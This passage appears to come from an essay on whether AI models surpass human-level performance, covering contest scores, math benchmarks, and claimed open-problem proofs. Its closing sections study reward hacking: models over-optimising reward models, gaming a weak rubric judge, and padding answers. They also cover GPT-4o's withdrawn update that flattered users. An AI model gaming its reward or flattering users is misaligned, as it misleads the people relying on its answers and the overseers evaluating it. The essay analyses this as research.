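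Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that the cutoff for a gold medal depends only on how the students do, which makes the medal a poor measure of machines. The cutoff was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold in 2026 but not in 2025. Problems that are hard for people may also be easy for a model. In 2025, AI systems solved five problems and failed on the one hard problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* judged that the five were easy to medium and required only abilities that earlier models had already demonstrated.

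In July 2026, models solved all six problems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a score of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42. According to GMA Network, the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organisers for grading.

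Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that only these two results went through official grading. It also describes a separate test by the investor Deedy Das, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI also scored 42. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude graded that test, so its scores are much weaker evidence than marks from the IMO.

### Claude's perfect score

Anthropic also ran its own test on the 2026 problems, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 describes most of the conditions in detail. The model had no tools and no time limit, but each solution was limited to 256,000 output tokens, so the 24 solutions that counted totaled at most about six million tokens. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July and the model was released on 24 July, so the problems had little chance to enter its training data.

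Anthropic had the model write four independent solutions to each problem. One attempt ran out of tokens, so Anthropic repeated it at a lower effort setting. A panel of three models, two of them Anthropic's own, accepted all 24 solutions. This is stronger than a best-of-four result, since any choice among the solutions would have given the same score.

The grading is the weaker part. A model wrote the marking scheme, which Anthropic checked against published solutions, and models from the same company may miss the same errors. But human experts also graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave all six full marks, enough for a score of 42. The other 18 solutions, which only models graded, support the claim that the model reliably scores this well. The result is well documented, but it is still a company's claim because Anthropic organised the grading.

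### Programming contests

Programming contests are easier to grade because a program runs each submission on hidden test data. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, university teams of three share one computer and have five hours for 12 problems. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, then by total time, with 20 minutes added for each rejected attempt at a problem they eventually solve.

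The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows St. Petersburg State University in first place with 11 of 12 problems solved. The team solved its eleventh two minutes before the end and submitted nothing for problem C. OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI says that its system received the same problem file and five-hour limit as the human teams, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions.

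GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved the hardest one on its ninth attempt. The winning team never needed more than three attempts at a problem. The eight rejected attempts would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's time, but this would not have changed its rank, because time only breaks ties and no team solved all 12. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have ranked second. The University of Tokyo, which finished second, also solved 10 but took 1,116 minutes.

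At the IOI in August 2026, a larger system from Ginsburg's project competed under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ginsburg's team specialised the larger model for contests by imitation learning alone, so the result seems to bear directly on the target version of the objection. However, it doesn't show what a model could do by imitating people, because the training material included reasoning written by models and the system used feedback during the contest to improve its answers.

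### A contest with the best programmers

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan, a stronger field than student contests offer. In July 2026, OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match against them. In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no finalist solved problem C or problem E, so the 12 finalists together solved at most three of the five problems.

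Contamination is unlikely because the problems were new and the system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. The system failed at both several times and needed about three hours for one of them, but it finished the contest within the seven hours allowed.

The main inequality was in computing power. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 inside a small program that increases the computing power used on each problem. Each finalist worked alone and had the same seven hours. OpenAI also sponsored the event, although the match was public and people outside the company followed its progress. These conditions make the match a poor comparison of efficiency, but a sound one of what each side could solve in the time allowed.

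Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the competition's algorithm division a year earlier.

A test from November 2026 is much less controlled. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes giving three models a problem from a contest held five days earlier on the website Codeforces. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, after almost 110 minutes of a two-hour contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. Both programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable one on 10,000 small cases.

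However, the models had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven. The testers also graded the programs on their own computer instead of submitting them to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program. It tried to write a script to test its idea, but the testers had switched off its tools, so the failure may reflect the set-up more than the model's ability.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

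FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. A program can check each answer, so a model does not have to supply a proof. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no model had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

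The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The first score may have been too low, since correct solutions can be marked wrong when the answer key has errors. But this cannot explain most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and every fault had hidden a correct answer, the first score would still have been under 50 percent.

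Tier 4 also differs from a contest because it has no human competitors. The percentage of problems solved does not show how a mathematician with the same time and tools would have done.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that require little specialised knowledge. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out its rules and goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans can solve all the games. The best model scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

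GPT-6 Astra received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Context is the text available to a model as it works. In a long game, the record of earlier moves can become too long to fit, so how a harness shortens it affects what the model can still use.

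The standard score is better for comparing models because they all use the same harness. The higher score may better show what a customer could do with the complete product. Neither gives a clear margin over people, because a human figure of 100 percent could mean that everybody solved every game or only that at least one person solved each game.

High scores can also come from training aimed at one kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites a commentator named Ning, who found that Opus 5 had improved far less on a similar test called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected developers to focus on ARC-AGI-3 first because it was the best-known target, and thought the skill might broaden later, as it had in coding.

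### The human levels these results pass

| Result | Human level reached | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points at the 2025 IMO | Well above the typical person | The best students scored higher, including five with full marks |
| 42 points at the 2026 IMO | Equal to the best student contestants | Professional mathematicians did not compete, and 42 is the maximum |
| First-place scores on the 2025 ICPC and 2026 IOI problems | Above the best student team and the best student | Professional programmers did not compete |
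| AtCoder final, 2026 | Above the best living experts at short programming problems | The problems' authors knew how to solve them |
| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Probably above any single expert, because the problems cover many fields | The authors together know all the answers |
| ARC-AGI-3, either harness | About the level of the typical person at most | People can solve all the games |

None of these results meets the highest standard, which is to surpass everything humanity has discovered so far. Someone had to know each answer before it could be scored, so even a perfect score stays within what people already know. None of the 12 finalists solved AtCoder's problem E, but its writers had a solution before the contest began. OpenAI's system was better than the finalists at finding a solution under time pressure.

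AtCoder's heuristic division comes closer to removing this limit. Contestants write programs for an open-ended task with no known best answer, so scores can keep rising. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model there in 2025. OpenAI won easily in 2026, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed people would need at least a few more days to match the score. That is a large lead in a contest, but the problem was new, so people had not spent years looking for a better solution.

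## Results that no human had found before

Unlike a contest problem, an open problem has no known answer, so a model that solves one has produced something that was in nobody's text. Anyone who holds the information version of the objection then has to explain where the solution came from. But a claim that a model solved an open problem needs more scrutiny than a contest score. The solution may be wrong, or someone may have published it years ago. An ordinary search program may have produced most of the solution, and whoever chose the problem may have known that it was close to being solved.

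### Proposing programs and keeping the best

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported an early success in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that runs and scores whatever the model writes. People supply the evaluator and a program outline with one function to improve. The model receives a few of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one. If the new version scores well, the system keeps it and uses it in later prompts.

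One of the problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had built contained 496 of them. FunSearch found one with 512. The model wrote a short function that ranked the points, and the rest of the program went down the ranking and added each point that did not complete a line.

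Anyone can confirm that the new cap set is correct by checking about 131,000 pairs of points, because each pair determines the one point that would complete its line. But people chose the problem and reduced it to ranking points, and the evaluator had to pick out the model's rare good ideas from many bad ones.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works the same way but can rewrite much longer programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers). Each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

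People also knew methods that needed fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but these rely on $xy$ being equal to $yx$. That isn't true of matrices, so these methods can't be applied to blocks to multiply larger matrices. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that works on blocks and needs only 47 multiplications, but it is limited to arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For complex numbers, the record for methods that work on blocks was still 49.

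A method with 48 multiplications has the form

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij} A_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j,k} v^{(r)}_{jk} B_{jk}\Big), \qquad C_{ik} = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w^{(r)}_{ik}\, m_r$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two matrices, $C$ is their product, and each $m_r$ is one of the 48 multiplications. The task is to find the 2,304 coefficients $u$, $v$ and $w$. A computer can instantly check a proposed set by expanding the products and comparing 4,096 numbers. Finding a correct set by guesswork is hopeless, because even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{1099}$ sets to try.

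AlphaEvolve's language model repeatedly rewrote a program that looks for the coefficients by numerical optimisation, and one version of that program found a solution with 48 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a "meta-search". The model contributed ideas about how to search, and conventional computation found the coefficients. The lectures also report that, across the 54 matrix sizes DeepMind tried, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, so it fell short on two.

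The small saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, it removes about 12 percent of the multiplications. For matrices with $n$ rows, the number of multiplications grows as $n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method.

Other researchers soon improved the result. In June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had reduced the other operations, such as additions, to 204. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices this way takes about $7.375\,n^{2.792}$ operations in total, compared with about $6\,n^{2.807}$ for a well-known variant of Strassen's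 method. If both methods are applied all the way down to single numbers, the new one needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. That is true only for this case, because people have known since the late 1970s of methods whose operation counts grow more slowly with matrix size than Strassen's. The best of them have an exponent of about 2.37, although they are useless in practice. The paper also objects that no human can explain why AlphaEvolve's coefficients work as well as they do. This makes the coefficients harder for people to learn from, though not less correct.

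AlphaEvolve has since helped to lower the exponent itself. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the researchers built an optimisation program and then had AlphaEvolve modify it. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. They then recalculated the final bound in exact fractions so that a rounding error could not produce a false record.

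### Sixty-eight open problems

Old results are easy to mistake for new ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found published solutions that were missing from Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős's problems.

OpenAI's later claims were better supported but left out the failures. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, OpenAI credits the mathematical arguments to its model and says that its staff helped to write the papers and formalise the proofs in Lean. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company also tried other major problems without success but did not say how many, so readers cannot work out the model's success rate.

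Epoch AI designed a test to supply the missing number. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered both difficult and significant from the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers and some standard software.

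A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which cost $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to five. Astra solved the first two problems every time, over ten attempts in total, but solved two of the others only once in three attempts.

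Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that money went to problems that Astra never solved, because nobody could tell beforehand which ones it could solve.

This is unusually clean evidence against the information version. The problems were open when Bloom chose them, he does not work for an AI company, and Lean checked the proofs. The models' training data ended before anyone had published a solution. The models also worked without the kind of human-written outline that FunSearch needed, although they could use Lean to check whether they had finished.

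The score may be too low, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another well-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone. Many of the solutions came from a single release of manuscripts by OpenAI in October.

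### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced an unreleased model's proof that such a flow can blow up.

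According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had about 100 agents, or copies of the model working together, tackle a problem about the Euler equations that is related to the Navier–Stokes problem. They solved it in 50 hours. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, about as much text as a million novels. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

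Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the proof is correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". The mismatch that Anders Hansen's team found between the paper and the Lean code also makes the proof harder to learn from, because someone reading the paper may be following a different proof from the one that Lean checked.

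The proof uses an outside force on the fluid. Clay's rules allow this, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted before it can win the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The knowledge that this problem was ready to be solved came from people. OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected the problem OpenAI chose to be the next Millennium problem solved. The cost of Epoch AI's failed attempts shows that it is valuable to know when a problem is ready.

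By late November, claims had appeared about three more problems on the Millennium list. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes two of them, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes the third, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces.

| Claim | Formal check | What people had confirmed by late November 2026 |
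|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepts the proof, but it differs from the written paper | Experts believe it is correct, and Clay has not finished its review |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, half of a Millennium problem (OpenAI, October) | Lean accepts about a million lines of code | Five physicists convened by OpenAI agree that the code states the right problem, but the 1,147-page written proof is unpublished |
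| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Lean accepts 17 million lines of code | Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof, but nobody has read the whole argument |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | A file of numerical data needed for a key step is missing | Nobody outside the team has been able to check it fully |

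### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, announcing the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most required far less computation than the Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American found that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

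OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a published result. No one could expect the same rate on other problems, because OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results were significant enough to publish. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed on.

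The most ambitious claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists this among the results mathematicians had yet to confirm when the manuscripts came out. Another manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that this manuscript did not follow the standard procedure and that a person edited it for readability. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, if it holds up, would make this result redundant.

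In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the manuscripts not checked in Lean may contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

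Few specialists have had time to assess much of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and Lean had checked only one. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but also expects some serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

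The Erdős problems are probably the best evidence in the release. Bloom selected them before anyone knew which ones a model could solve, so critics cannot dismiss the solutions as answers to questions nobody cared about. It is too early to say how many results in the manuscripts without a Lean proof are both new and correct.

### Who already knew

Disputes about credit matter to the information version because they are also about where the information came from. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

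If the group is right, the discovery was new to the published literature, but some people already knew of it. Claude may still have contributed a step that the researchers lacked, but the information it got from them would count as human data, even though it was never on the public internet. To judge the case fairly, we would need a record of what the group gave the model and what the model added. The case matters because biology, unlike mathematics, depends on measurements.

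A similar question arose over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts of their work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI denied it, saying its own investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. The pair had been working on a different problem, blow-up in the Euler equations with an external force, so their drafts would not have contained the finished proof. The drafts could still have contained useful ideas, so an outside investigation would carry more weight than the company's own.

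Cases like these weaken the usual test for novelty, which is to search published papers for the result. Even if nobody had published it, someone may have typed the main idea into a chatbot.

### Does recombining known methods count?

Some people accept that these results are new and correct but argue that a model has only recombined methods that people invented, so it has not gone beyond human data. The Yang–Mills proof fits this description well, since it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told The Economist that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

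Human discoveries often recombine existing ideas too. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem people had solved before 2026, by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun in the early 1980s. Nobody concludes that Perelman failed to go beyond what mathematicians already knew. If recombination does not count as discovery, then most human mathematicians have never broken through the human-data ceiling either, and the ceiling gives no reason to expect models to stop at human level.

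Perelman combined existing parts, but he also invented new techniques to revive Hamilton's stalled programme. Nobody outside OpenAI and its committee can judge whether the company's model did anything comparable, because the written Yang–Mills proof is still secret. The division of labour is clearer for the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand.

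The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge with an image borrowed from another mathematician, Daniel Litt. In a library that holds every possible book, Alpöge had found the one with the proof. The image also applies to the claim that all consequences of the axioms are already in the data. Such a library holds far more books with faulty proofs than with valid ones, so it is useless to anyone who cannot tell them apart. Finding a book with a valid proof there is what mathematicians normally call discovering a proof.

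A narrower form of the reply, which is harder to answer, is that models can complete what people have started but cannot find the questions and concepts that open up a new subject. People chose the cap set problem, the matrix sizes, the Erdős problems and the Millennium problems, so none of these results tests that claim. Some of the 722 manuscripts might test it, because several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself, but OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

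The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, would be another test. Witten thinks a model would have no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

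## Training where no automatic check exists

Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, but no program can check whether an essay is convincing or a business strategy is wise. To use RL on such tasks, developers need a substitute for the verifier, and most substitutes depend on human judgement or on a model trained to predict it. According to the feedback version of the objection, a model trained this way can improve only as far as its judge can distinguish better answers from worse ones.

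### Rewards learned from people's preferences

The most established substitute is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second language model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that predicts their choices, usually through the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A lead of one point means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody will ever read. RL adjusts the language model to maximise

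$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike the answers it learned from.

A reward model learns its raters' mistakes and also makes new ones. For example, if raters often prefer long answers because those answers contain more information, the reward model may reward length itself, and RL will then teach the language model to pad its answers.

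### Choosing with an imperfect judge

Suppose that a model writes 16 answers to a question and a judge picks the one it scores highest. Let quality $q$ and score $s$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \rho\, s$$

The highest of 16 scores is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would gain that much over a random choice, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would gain half of it, 0.88. Even this mediocre judge would, on average, pick an answer better than about 81 percent of the model's answers.

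The calculation assumes that scores are as informative about the best answers as about ordinary ones. A judge might instead be reliable up to a score of 1, which 84 percent of answers fall below, and be easily fooled above it. Higher scores beyond that point might say nothing more about quality, or they might go to answers that impress by exaggerating, so that quality falls as fast as it had risen. The table gives the gain over a random choice in each case:

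| Answers to choose from | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.5 throughout | Quality levels off above a score of 1 | Quality falls above a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

In the last column, a more thorough search makes the result worse, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is worse than one picked at random. A test on ordinary answers might not reveal the problem, because the overall correlation is still 0.43 when quality levels off and 0.36 when it falls.

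The correlation also has to hold among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good replies. Choosing replies by GPT-5's scores achieved 21 percent of the possible gain from a perfect choice. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. When it compared two replies directly instead of scoring each alone, the share of the possible gain rose to 61 percent, although some of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply that was easy to reject.

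### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimised too strongly against an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices between answers. They then optimised language models against these smaller models, either with RL or by choosing the best of $n$ answers.

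True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the change in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model (this $\beta$ is not the penalty in the RL objective). Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. RL followed a similar curve. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and so did more comparisons, but a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a small one.

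Random errors in the reward cannot explain the fall, because they only make the gain smaller than the score suggests, as in the column where the correlation stays at 0.5. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from, for which a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) re-examines the question using a 70-billion-weight model as the measure of true quality. Its formula also includes the amount of preference data the reward model learned from, and it explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the paper's results.

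*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward errors do the most damage when they affect the best answers. The ideal solution to the RL objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 1 is 148 times as large as for one with a reward of 0.5, so training soon depends almost entirely on the answers with the highest rewards. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10 percent of answers correctly still came close to the best possible result, while one that reversed the order of the top answers led to collapse.

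A similar problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of its release in April 2025. The model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Those ratings came from real people, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would not have solved the problem.

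### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall score with a list of criteria for each prompt, and another model, acting as judge, decides whether an answer meets each one. With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose answers to a medical question are graded on three criteria: naming the right diagnosis (weight 1), recognising an emergency (weight 1) and mentioning the usual treatment (weight 0.3). An answer that names the right diagnosis and mentions the usual treatment but misses the emergency scores 1.3/2.3, or about 0.57.

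Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 20.4 percent when trained to imitate expert answers, and 23.9 percent after RL with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. RL with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers reached 35.9 percent, about the same as the 34.8 percent with human-written rubrics. When the model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0 percent, so expert knowledge still mattered. In the rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up fixed weights for each criterion.

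GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in that study and also graded its main results, so part of the gain may have come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this possibility directly. They trained a similar Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria that each trained model had newly learned to satisfy:

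| Judge during training | Field | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. The judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for claims that an answer only implied. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

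Even with the stronger judge, the medical model's improvement depended on the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues note that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Such criteria are easy to write, but no one can list every way an answer might mislead.

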